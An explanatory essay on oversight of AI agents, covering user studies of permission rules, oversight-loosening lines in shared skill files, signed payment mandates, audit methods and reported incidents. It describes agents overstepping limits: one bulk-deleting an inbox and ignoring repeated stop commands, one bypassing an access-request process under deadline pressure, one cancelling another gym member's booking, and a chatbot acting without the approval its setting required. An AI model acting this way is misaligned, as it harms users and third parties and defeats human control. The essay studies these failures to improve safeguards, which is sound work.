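People may be better at stopping an agent that tries to read their messages than at spotting a dangerous line of code. They may do better still if they set standing rules beforehand instead of answering a prompt each time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested standing rules with 113 Americans from outside the software industry.

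Each participant spent about 11 minutes supervising a simulated assistant through one day of travel. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages and announcing the trip publicly.

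Thirty-four people had to allow or refuse every action. Another 44 had automated review, in which a language model had sorted the actions before the study. The model let eight actions run, passed ten to the user, including all seven overreaching ones, and blocked none. The remaining 35 people set four standing rules before the day began, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five required actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

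### One action under three designs

In the evening, the assistant tries to read the user's private messages, which none of her tasks requires. All 34 participants who had to approve every action saw a prompt about this, and 22 (65%) refused. With automated review, the model referred the action to all 44 participants, and 25 (57%) refused.

Under standing rules, the outcome depended first on each participant's rule for private information. The software blocked the action without asking for the ten who had chosen "never" and ran it for the two who had chosen "allow". The other 23 had chosen "ask" and saw the same prompt as everybody else, but only six of them refused. Together, rules and refusals blocked the action in 16 of 35 cases (46%).

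The results for all seven overreaching actions follow the same pattern.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked by users at a prompt | 59.6% | 53.9% | 26.9% |
| Overreach blocked by users' rules | – | – | 12.7% |
| Total overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

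After adjustment for the action and the order of events, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than those with automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went through under all three designs.

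Even the lowest of these block rates is far above the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described everyday actions in plain words, and no participant had to answer 50 of them. Participants also had more reason to be alert, because more than a third of the actions were overreach. But a larger share of overreach didn't obviously help. Under automated review, seven of the ten prompts were overreach and people spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight, yet they blocked no more of the overreach than people who saw all 18 prompts.

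Standing rules also did not reliably save time. They took an adjusted 13 seconds less than approval of every action, with a confidence interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Setting the rules took about 31 seconds, which a user would not have to repeat the next day. On these averages, she would then save about 45 seconds a day, worth $0.37 at the $30 an hour used earlier, but let through 1.4 more overreaching actions. The saving would be worthwhile only if each of those actions cost her less than about 26 cents, and one of them might be the $12 insurance.

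### What an "ask" rule postpones

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Under these rules, participants were prompted about 199 overreaching actions and allowed 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

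In incomplete-contract terms, "allow" and "never" settle a class of actions in advance, while "ask" leaves it open and keeps residual control with the user. An "ask" rule is easy to write because the user doesn't have to imagine the cases it will cover, but answering each prompt later took about nine seconds in this experiment. Unlike the well-informed firms in Grossman and Hart's model, a user at a prompt has a one-sentence description and limited patience, so she may decide badly even though she keeps control of the decision.

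Postponing a decision makes sense if the user will learn something from the prompt that she can't know beforehand, such as the price or the recipient. Before the simulated day, participants judged two examples from each category, such as a small necessary fee and an optional extra that nobody had requested. In 66 cases they gave different answers to the two examples, and 53 of those became "ask" rules. This is understandable, because one spending rule had to cover both the airport ride and the lounge pass. But in another 22 cases, participants answered "do it automatically" twice or "never" twice, and only 11 of those became the matching rule, so some people evidently had a firm view but would not set it as a rule.

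Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked no required action. If all 35 participants had chosen it, the total share of overreach blocked would have risen from 39.6% to 54.3%, about the same as under automated review. But participants couldn't have known when they set the rule that both actions would be overreach.

Whether "ask" is better than "never" depends on how well the user will judge the prompts. Suppose half of the purchases an agent proposes are worth $4 to her and the other half cost her $12. Each prompt costs her 7.5 cents of time, she never refuses a good purchase, and she refuses a share *c* of the bad ones. The average value of "ask" per proposed purchase is

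2 − 6(1 − *c*) − 0.075 dollars

A "never" rule is worth zero, and an "allow" rule loses $4. An "ask" rule beats "never" only if *c* is above about 0.68. Yan's participants with "ask" rules refused 33% of the time, and at that rate "ask" loses about $2.09 per purchase. A user who expects to click through prompts would do better to forbid the whole category, even though she would miss the good purchases.

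### Approving more and feeling just as much in control

Participants with standing rules allowed 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for participants asked to approve each action and 46% for those with automated review. They also had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions. Part of this difference arises because people with a "never" rule weren't asked about the actions they were most likely to refuse. But if they had refused every time, and people with an "allow" rule had approved every time, the approval rate with standing rules would still have been 60%.

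Yan's data cannot explain the rest. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already taken precautions, or people may have assumed that an action that reached them had passed some check. An experimenter could test the first explanation by having one group write rules and another write none, then showing both groups all 18 prompts.

Some participants also approved actions they had earlier opposed. The "ask" rules produced 56 prompts about kinds of overreach that the participant had said the assistant should never carry out. Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases, and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or simply let the action through.

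At the end, participants rated how in control they had felt on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings were high under all three designs, with no reliable difference between standing rules and either of the others, though groups of 34 to 44 people are too small to rule out a modest difference. A 20-point fall in the share of overreach blocked did not come with reliably lower ratings, so a provider could not rely on a satisfaction survey to detect such a fall. This may be because people judge their control by the formal authority they hold. Everyone could refuse at least some actions, and those with "ask" rules had chosen to be consulted.

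They may also have felt in control because they got what they wanted. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned tasks, whether or not the participant minded. Phoning the airport met this definition, yet 88% of those who approved every action allowed it, as did all 31 people whose rules triggered a prompt about it. Without the phone call, the block rates would be about 68%, 60% and 45%, so the designs would still differ.

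Standing rules scored 3.3 points below automated review on agreement with participants' own earlier answers, but the confidence interval ran from 10.8 points below to 4.2 above. The evidence that people with rules let through more unrequested actions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they got less of what they wanted. On the final screen, Yan asked participants to mark each action that had run as fine, unwanted or unsure. The number marked unwanted would be a closer measure of residual loss than the block rate.

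### Late recruits and a scripted day

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone. The initial randomised sample had 94 people, only 16 of whom set rules. In that sample, the standing-rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people who approved every action (9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than people with automated review (4.4 to 33.5). Including the later recruits made the result smaller, so they did not create it.

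The original standing-rules group had only 16 of the 94 people, though, which is a little odd. If each design was equally likely, a group that small or smaller would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. The assignment may not have been equal, or more people may have quit when they reached the extra step of writing rules. If the impatient ones quit, those who stayed would not be comparable with the other groups. Counts of how many people started under each design would help settle this.

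The actions were scripted and nobody's money or messages were at stake. A real assistant would probably overreach less often than seven times in 18, which might make users less watchful. The designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. The four categories were broad, which may have led people to choose "ask" more often than they would have with narrower ones.

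Yan, the paper's only author, wrote the actions and decided which were overreach. But Yan registered the analysis in advance, and two predictions failed: standing rules did not reliably save time, and they did not match people's preferences better than automated review did. This makes it less likely that Yan's expectations shaped the findings.

### Rules that people write elsewhere

People seem more willing to commit to a rule when it is narrower. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people whether an imaginary assistant could share specific pieces of data for specific requests. On average, participants chose "always" for 34% of the decisions and "never" for 11%. They wanted to be asked again for the other 55%, well below the 81% in Yan's experiment. The type of data matters too. For financial data, they wanted to be asked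 again 61% of the time, close to the 66% of Yan's participants who chose "ask" for private information.

Among the software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, about half set limits on an agent in advance, 22% refuse blanket permission, and 21% approve requests by default. Sixty-two percent said they would never grant access to sensitive data, whereas 29% of Yan's participants chose "never" for private information. The practitioners may have more to protect, or people may find it easier to say "never" in a survey than to set a rule that will take effect.

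Long use may also encourage people to write "allow" rules. According to the newsletter The AI Marketing Collective, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. The newsletter attributes its figures to the vendor, so this one is second-hand. If it is right, people who face prompts every day are much more willing to write "allow" rules than Yan's participants, who faced only 18 actions and chose "allow" for 7% of their rules.

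Developers also write rules in ordinary prose, in a file called CLAUDE.md that Claude Code reads as instructions. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public files of this kind and found 870 passages that a language model classified as security rules. By the strictest standard, only 4.4% of these rules (2.6% to 6.7%) had a built-in Claude Code control that could enforce them in full without extra code, and by the loosest, about 16% did.

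Suppose a developer's instruction file for an agent includes the rules "never run npm publish" and "never put customer secrets in logs". A built-in control can block the npm command, which would release a software package to the public, but it can't enforce the rule about secrets, because that requires judging what counts as a secret. The developer gets no sign of this difference and depends on the model to follow the second rule. The owner of an inbox depended on her agent in the same way when she told it to confirm before deleting messages, and it began deleting them without confirming.

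A rule without a built-in control may still be protected by a team's own checks. Most of the files came from new and little-known projects. Yan's search method found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files that a person read in full, so the percentages describe the rules that the search could find, mostly explicit commands with words such as "must" or "never".

Rules that software can enforce tend to be blunt. Soldani explains that Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and stops at the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. A broad prohibition therefore can't have exceptions. If a shopping agent worked the same way, a user could not forbid all purchases except airport rides, and might settle for having the agent ask before each purchase.

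*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a filesystem in which users set broad defaults and add exceptions as needed. When prompted, a user can refuse and tell the system not to ask again, which makes the refusal a standing rule. Yan's experiment paper similarly suggests that software could detect repeated approvals, such as those for messages to the same person, and offer a narrow rule for the user to confirm.

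Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. This concern applies strongly to Yan's participants, who approved two-thirds of the overreach in their prompts. Software that learned from their clicks might have offered to allow that overreach permanently. Asking the user to confirm the new rule helps only if she reads that request more carefully than the earlier ones.

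Even a "never" rule works only if the software recognises the actions it covers. Yan built a prototype in which a language model sorted tools into categories from their names and descriptions. In a simulation with "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should not have. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised false alarms to 7%. The experiment itself used fixed categories, so these errors did not affect its results.

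### What permission settings do in practice

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They separated three steps: how a user states a rule, how the system turns it into an internal policy, and how the system enforces that policy. A user can lose control at any step. A language model may misinterpret a clear rule, or the system may record the rule correctly but rely on the agent to obey it.

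None of the 21 proposals reviewed met all three criteria: making few demands on the user, defining rules formally, and enforcing them predictably without an AI model's judgment. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. A user who can't withdraw a standing rule loses some of the residual control she had before she wrote it.

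The commercial agents generally did better at letting users change their permissions, but they tended either to ask the user constantly or to let a language model decide with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no such settings and opened Gmail without asking. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let users switch automated review on or off, but only for all tools at once.

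Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it, and anyone could reopen them from the history. As far as they could tell, a user could revoke access permanently only by using the operating system's own controls or uninstalling the app.

They also found that an "ask" setting doesn't always lead to a question. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and later said it had inferred permission from the request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. By contrast, Yan's participants could rely on an "ask" rule to produce a prompt.

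Michael and Roesner tested these products in May and June 2026, and the companies may have changed them since. The researchers could not see the internal policies, so they inferred the rules from what the agents did. For the email draft, the evidence was an entry in the browser's developer console that marked the action as not requiring approval.

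## Auditing what an agent was allowed to do

Settling a dispute about an agent requires better records than Michael and Roesner had. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes sign-in standards, says that after an agent has paid for something, fraud teams and regulators still need to know what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Some of this information is in files that the user did not write.

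### A line in somebody else's file

A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. People write skills for jobs such as publishing software, and others copy them freely. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub repositories for lines that change how much control a person has over the agent.

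They illustrate the problem with an invented skill called "release-helper", described as "Tag and publish a release". One of its steps is to push the release tag "without confirmation". Suppose a developer installs it after telling her agent to check with her before publishing anything. She may have read only the description, and the agent doesn't load the rest until she asks for a release. The agent then has two conflicting instructions. If it follows the skill, it publishes the release without her approval. In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, she no longer belongs to the smallest group that can publish the release, because of an instruction written by someone who has never heard of her project.

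How well a check protects the user depends on what enforces it. A line in a skill can't switch off an approval prompt that the software imposes, but it can cancel one that exists only because the user asked for it. It can also lead the agent to bypass an enforced check, for example by telling it to add an option that skips a project's automatic tests.

Sanko and Tian split the files into sentences, bullet points, table cells and lines of code, and kept the 1.37 million that matched at least one of 36 patterns, such as "without asking". Patterns alone can't show what a line does, since "Push without confirmation" loosens oversight in a list of steps but tightens it under the heading "Never". Coders therefore record whether a line concerns human control over the agent, whether it instructs the agent or only describes something, and whether it leaves the person with more control or less. They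 also record what the instruction acts on, such as confirmation or reporting, and whether a loosening instruction applies only under certain conditions.

Sanko labelled or reviewed 2,097 lines, and the language model Claude Opus 5.5 independently labelled 1,000 of them. On the final test set of 400 lines, their labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An earlier round with a less precise scheme had reached 0.67. Sanko was the only human coder and settled every disagreement, so a second person might have labelled some lines differently.

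In the hand-labelled sample of lines that matched a pattern, 36.4% tightened oversight, 13.3% loosened it, and the rest did neither. Most lines in a skill match no pattern. Using a classifier trained on the labels, Sanko and Tian estimate that 5.8% of skills contain at least one loosening line. A developer who installed ten skills at random would have about a 45% chance of getting at least one such line. About 70% of loosening lines apply unconditionally.

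Some of the loosening lines take little authority away from the user. About a third have the agent run a command with an option that skips the command's own question, such as whether to install a package. The agent would often have answered that question itself. Without the lines that skip these questions, the loosening share would be about 9%. The 27% that drop a confirmation and the 16% that tell the agent not to stop are more serious, although some of the latter only keep the agent working after a failed test.

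However, from a random sample of 249 skills, Sanko and Tian estimate that their search patterns found only about 32% of loosening lines (14% to 75%) and 16% of tightening ones (10% to 25%), so tightening lines may outnumber loosening ones by even more than the search found. But an agent that ignores a tightening line may publish something it shouldn't, which is worse than the unnecessary question it asks when it ignores a loosening one. Sanko and Tian studied what the files contain, so how often agents obey either kind of line is an open question.

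Loosening lines are more common where mistakes can do more damage. Among skills that matched a pattern, 38.8% of those using "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights, contained a loosening line, compared with 16.7% of the rest. Part of the gap arises because skills that use "sudo" contain more oversight language of every kind. After controlling for the amount of that language, their odds of containing a loosening line were still 1.7 times those of the other skills.

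When people copied and edited a skill, 92% to 97% of the edited versions kept its oversight instructions unchanged, depending on how Sanko and Tian defined a copy. Changes to these instructions mostly come from the skill's original authors. Some new releases of popular skill collections added automatic commits or an instruction not to announce each commit, and others removed an instruction to ask the user before the next step. A developer could lose a check when she installs an update, even if she read the first version carefully.

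Security scanners offer little help in finding loosening lines, because they look for malicious code and these lines contain none. The better of two open-source scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector with a language model switched on, found 46% of the loosening lines in the test set. Only 27% of the lines it flagged were loosening, and the rest included safeguards such as "do not auto-approve". When Sanko and Tian gave the same language model their coding scheme, it found 61% of the loosening lines, and 71% of its flags were correct. The test set contained only 61 loosening lines, so these rates are rough.

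### One purchase with a signed mandate

Instruction files show what an agent was told, which may differ from what its user agreed to. A signed mandate is meant to record that agreement. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on payment standards. The current version, 0.2, dates from 28 April 2026 and added support for purchases made while the user is away, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

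AP2's *Flow Examples* set out the steps of a purchase. For example, a user wants a particular pair of running shoes for less than $100. On Monday they cost $94, and she has her phone in her hand. Her agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a digitally signed checkout that lists the goods and the price. The agent then drafts two mandates, a checkout mandate for the shop and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money.

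A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows her both mandates. She confirms with a fingerprint, and her key signs them. A hash ties the mandates to the shop's checkout. This short code would change if anybody altered the price or the shoes. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandate and issues a token for this purchase. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the cart, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same checkout. Both return signed receipts.

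Now suppose the shoes cost $120 on Monday. The user signs "open" mandates, which limit the purchase to these shoes, in her size, for at most $100, instead of approving a finished cart. The mandates include the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. On Thursday the price falls to $94. The agent gets a signed checkout from the shop, signs the final mandates with its own key, and sends them with the open mandates she signed on Monday.

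| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The finished cart and the payment | Limits on what the agent may buy and spend |
| Who signs the final mandates | The user | The agent |
| What the shop can verify | The signature is valid and the cart is the one the shop offered | The same, plus the signature on the limits and whether the cart meets each limit |

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop must run these checks in code, without a language model. Code can easily test "at most $100". But AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also gives the example of two concert tickets close to the main stage, which code can't check until somebody turns "close" into something like a list of seating blocks. If the shop can't resolve a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished cart. It can also require the user's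 confirmation when the request doesn't name a specific product.

The signature in the table isn't always the user's own, because AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign with its key after the user has consented on the provider's screen. The shop can then verify that the provider vouches for her consent, which is weaker evidence than a signature from a key that only she controls. AP2 also lets one company play several roles, so the company whose agent chose the shoes could also run the screen where she agreed to buy them and sign the record that she agreed.

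### Two names on one token

Much of what agents do involves no payment, and the records of that work may not name the user. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks her company's assistant for access to a customer dashboard. If the assistant works through a shared administrator account, the log will show that a service account granted the access, but not who requested it or whether anyone approved it.

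OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one application limited access to a user's account on another. An extension, OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), lets a token identify both the user and the assistant. The assistant presents one token for Emily and another for itself, and receives a new token with Emily as the subject and the assistant as the "actor". The dashboard can then log that the assistant acted for Emily, and block it from doing things that Emily could do herself. The standard also permits a token that names only Emily, in which case the dashboard can't distinguish the assistant's actions from hers.

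The difference matters when an agent tries to do more than it should. In the test that prompted the article, a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant was built to file access requests, but it skipped that step and tried to change the permission directly. If the token names the assistant, an application can refuse such an attempt even though the user's sign-in is valid. Emily's employer still has to decide how much she may delegate, and the dashboard has to enforce that limit.

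### What a valid signature doesn't prove

In an example from a legal commentary on Mondaq, a user tells an agent to reorder the usual printer toner, and the agent buys a substitute from a new seller and pays extra for overnight delivery. An office manager disputes the charge, and the platform replies that the purchase followed its substitution rule and was below the spending limit.

A signed mandate would make the platform's case look even better. Say the office manager had signed limits that allowed any toner compatible with her printer, from any seller, for up to $120 including delivery. Her usual cartridge costs $70. The agent paid $113 for another brand, including $25 for delivery. Every signature is valid and the purchase meets every limit, but she had a spare cartridge and would gladly have waited a week for the usual one.

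The record proves that the user accepted the limits, provided they were signed with her own key, but not that she wanted this brand, this seller or overnight delivery. Mondaq's commentary distinguishes the permission a system records from legal authority, which also depends on what the user communicated and how much discretion she gave. Agency law has its own tests for legal authority.

She could have ruled out the substitute by naming one product number. The agent would then have had to ask her or buy nothing when her usual cartridge was out of stock. Like a "never" rule, though, such a limit would also block some purchases she would have welcomed.

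The agent also drafts the limits. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants, but the agent must tell her what it expects to buy and get her approval. This step is much like any other approval prompt. Her fingerprint proves that she was there but not that she read the text. The signature also doesn't show what influenced the agent beforehand. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, concludes that manipulated catalogue data can lead to a valid set of mandates for a purchase the user never intended.

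Budgets that cover several purchases are harder to check. If a user allows $200 a month for groceries and her agent spends $60 at each of four shops, each shop sees only its own $60 sale, not the $240 total. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for card payments, has drafted a framework for a shared record that could track cumulative budgets and recurring purchases. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't currently share information routinely about what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

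Whether a user gets her money back may soon depend on such records. American Express published a framework for them in October 2026, though nobody was using it in live payments yet. The company plans to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's mistake, if a registered agent has sent it the customer's authenticated instructions. But ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice", so customers could have less protection when they rely more on an agent's judgment.

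### Testing whether approval works

Even a perfect record of approvals doesn't show that the person approving would have stopped anything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways for banks to test whether an approver would. The September 2026 working draft comes largely from MLCommons, a nonprofit known for AI benchmarks, and its lead author is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Under the proposal, a bank would state how independently each agent works, in what setting, which actions it can take and what controls apply, and support this with evidence.

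Hsu and colleagues' scale of autonomy runs from T0, where the agent can only read and suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. If the log shows that reviewers consistently approve actions by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, even if its settings require approval.

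That reclassification may still be too mild. An agent designed for T3 should recognise when it needs help, but one designed to ask about everything may be unable to. If it can't, and its reviewer has stopped reading its requests, nobody is checking for hard cases. The agent would in practice be acting alone, even though the bank's policy describes it as supervised.

In this invented example, two people review the same loan-processing agent. Each sees 400 real proposals in a month, plus 20 that the bank planted.

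| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to approve | 3 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Proposals edited before approval | 0% | 6% |
| Proposals rejected | 1% | 1% |
| Planted errors caught | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Approval latency is the time between a request and the answer. A reviewer who approves an application in three seconds probably hasn't read it, because that is too short to check the applicant's income. A long delay is weaker evidence of careful review, since the reviewer may have been away. The spread of times also matters, because an average can hide quick approvals. If 200 of a reviewer's 400 approvals took 2 seconds each and the rest took 60, the average would be 31 seconds, even though half were probably given without reading the application.

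The edit rate is the share of proposals that a reviewer changes before approving them. When a reviewer corrects a figure, that is good evidence that she read it and had her own view. But the edit rate, like the number of interventions, falls when the agent improves.

Both reviewers have the same rejection rate, although one of them barely reviews the proposals. Perhaps that reviewer rejects a few at random, while the other fixes mistakes in proposals she could have rejected. As with the override rate, nobody can interpret a 1% rejection rate without knowing how many proposals should have been rejected.

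Planted test actions directly measure the share of unwanted actions that a reviewer catches, at least for errors like the planted ones. From time to time, the bank inserts a proposal with a material error, such as the wrong applicant's income, and software blocks it before it can take effect. The method resembles Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, except that it tests the same reviewers repeatedly at their real work.

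A reviewer who catches one planted error out of 20 could have a true catch rate of up to about 25%, and one who catches 17 could have a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Twenty tests are therefore enough to tell these two reviewers apart, but not to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one. To estimate a catch rate of around 80% to within 10 percentage points, the bank would need about 60 planted errors.

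Reviewers will also adapt to the tests. If they know that the bank measures latency and counts edits, they can wait half a minute before clicking or make a trivial edit, such as moving a comma. They may also read more carefully if they expect planted errors, which is good for the bank's customers but means that the results no longer apply to workplaces without tests. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds need testing in real workplaces, and that staff need protection from employers who might use the results to punish them. They also leave open whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations.

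### Who audits, and at what cost

Hsu and colleagues propose three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own systems. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. The first two should be inexpensive, and the third costs more. A claim's overall level is the lowest level that any part of it reaches. If a bank pays for an independent check of its software controls but only asserts that its staff read what they approve, the whole claim is rated Level 1.

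An outside assessor would still depend on the bank for approval logs, because only logs from the actual deployment show how staff respond to requests. Hsu and colleagues do not specify who would qualify as an assessor or which conflicts of interest would disqualify someone. Audits also go out of date, and in both of Hsu and colleagues' worked examples the result is valid for a month, or until the bank makes a material change to the model, the tools or the controls.

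Reviewers' time is a small part of the cost of using planted errors, since 60 tests at 35 seconds each take 35 minutes. Writing realistic errors and building software that reliably stops them would probably cost far more, though a bank could spread that expense over many reviewers.

Instruction files are much cheaper to audit. At the prices Sanko and Tian report, their classifier could label all 1.37 million candidate lines for about $80, although it misses about 39% of loosening lines, and 30% of the lines it flags aren't loosening. A person could also start with the 960 most copied loosening lines, which account for half of all occurrences of loosening and would take a working day to read at 30 seconds each.

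A person who uses an agent to book hotels has no risk department to audit it. The agent's provider holds the logs and could plant test actions in her sessions with her consent, but it would be auditing its own product. An independent body could run these tests with volunteers who use agents from several providers, if the providers gave it access. Platforms deciding which agents to admit to their customers' accounts might also want such audits.

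### Gaps in the logs

A log can be accurate and still leave out why an action was allowed. If the release-helper skill led an agent to publish without asking, the log may show only a successful release. An auditor would need the version of the skill in force that day, because a later update may have removed the line responsible. For platforms on which staff build their own agents, Hsu and colleagues want a versioned registry of skills and tools, and a permanent record of what each session was allowed to do.

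Logs tend to omit options the user didn't see. When an agent shops for shoes, the signed checkout records the pair the user approved but not a cheaper pair the agent left out. To find out how much choice she had, an auditor would have to reconstruct the options available at that moment, which is hard because prices and stock change quickly. A record of what the screen displayed would at least show whether she could have known about a substitute or a delivery charge.

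The log is also less useful if the agent can alter it or produce its own approvals. Biometric Update's article recommends keeping refused attempts in a log that the agent can't edit. For higher-risk requests, it recommends a confirmation that the agent can't supply, such as a tap on a passkey.

Finally, an audit requires someone to keep the evidence and hand it over. AP2's specification says that mandates and receipts can together show what the user and each company saw, but it doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them or how to retrieve them. It names the shopping agent and the merchant as the parties that may be able to produce the checkout mandate. Unless the user has kept her own copy, she may have to ask one of them for the evidence in a dispute about what they did.

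## Two agents that exceeded their instructions, and the law of agency

The public evidence for two widely reported cases of overreach in 2026 consists mostly of what the users posted online or told reporters, including screenshots of their chats with the agent. This is weaker evidence than a signed mandate or a bank's approval log. Both users had OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Krebs (2026), in *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts*, writes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, including email, calendar, files and chat apps.

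### Deleted mail and an ignored stop command

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had tested the agent for weeks on a small inbox, where it worked well. In February 2026 she gave it her real inbox. In her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. Yue says her instruction got lost in the process, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

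According to Willison's description of Yue's screenshot, she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one of them with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

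TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026) writes in Fortune that it deleted the entire inbox. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

Her instruction existed only as text in the conversation, so nothing enforced it once the text was gone. She had asked for suggestions, which require an agent to read mail but not to delete it. Gmail lets an application request read-only access, which would have prevented the agent from deleting mail even after it lost her instruction. The weeks of successful trials were weak evidence because, according to Yue, the size of the real inbox triggered compaction.

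### Actions after the stop command

Yue had the right to stop the agent throughout, but for at least two minutes her messages had no effect. One way to measure revocation is to count the actions an agent completes between the user's stop command and the moment it stops. This overrun is roughly the agent's speed multiplied by the delay. The measure leaves out the time the user takes to notice a problem, which depends on her attention and what the screen shows.

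The screenshot shows the times of Yue's messages but not the number of deletions, so this example uses invented figures. An agent deletes 210 messages between 5:59 and 6:05, at a steady 35 a minute. If the user first tells it to stop at 6:01, the overrun is the 140 messages deleted after that, two-thirds of the total. A stop command that worked within five seconds would have reduced the overrun to about three messages.

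The result depends on which message counts as the stop command. "Do not do that" could refer to one particular command, whereas "Stop don't do anything" covers everything. Counting from 6:02 reduces the overrun from 140 messages to 105. A researcher comparing products should therefore fix the wording of the stop command in advance.

Harm may matter more than the number of actions. If the user can restore 90% of the 140 messages and each of the others is worth $5 to her, the overrun costs her $70, plus her time. For an agent that moves money, one further action could cost thousands. Stopping can also do harm, for example if the agent has cancelled the old flight but not yet booked the new one.

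A provider could measure all this by interrupting its agent at random points in long, harmless tasks. It should test each way of stopping the agent separately: a chat message, a stop button, withdrawal of access to the account, and shutting down the program. Yue's chat messages failed, and shutting down the program worked, but she had to be at the computer to do it. She would have learned little from an average of the two methods about what she could do from her phone. The provider should also report the worst cases, since one long overrun can do more damage than many short ones.

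### A place on a gym waiting list

In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Andrew Bird, head of AI at the Australian technology company Affinda, describes building an agent to book gym classes that fill up fast. Men's Fitness, citing an investigation by the broadcaster ABC News, reports that the agent found a weakness in the gym's booking software and could reserve classes weeks further ahead than the normal limit.

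*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class. After the agent told him about the early bookings, he asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent answered that it had tested whether it could cancel other people's reservations by cancelling the first person's, which moved Bird up to third. He told it to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't, and the other member would have had to rejoin at the back of the list.

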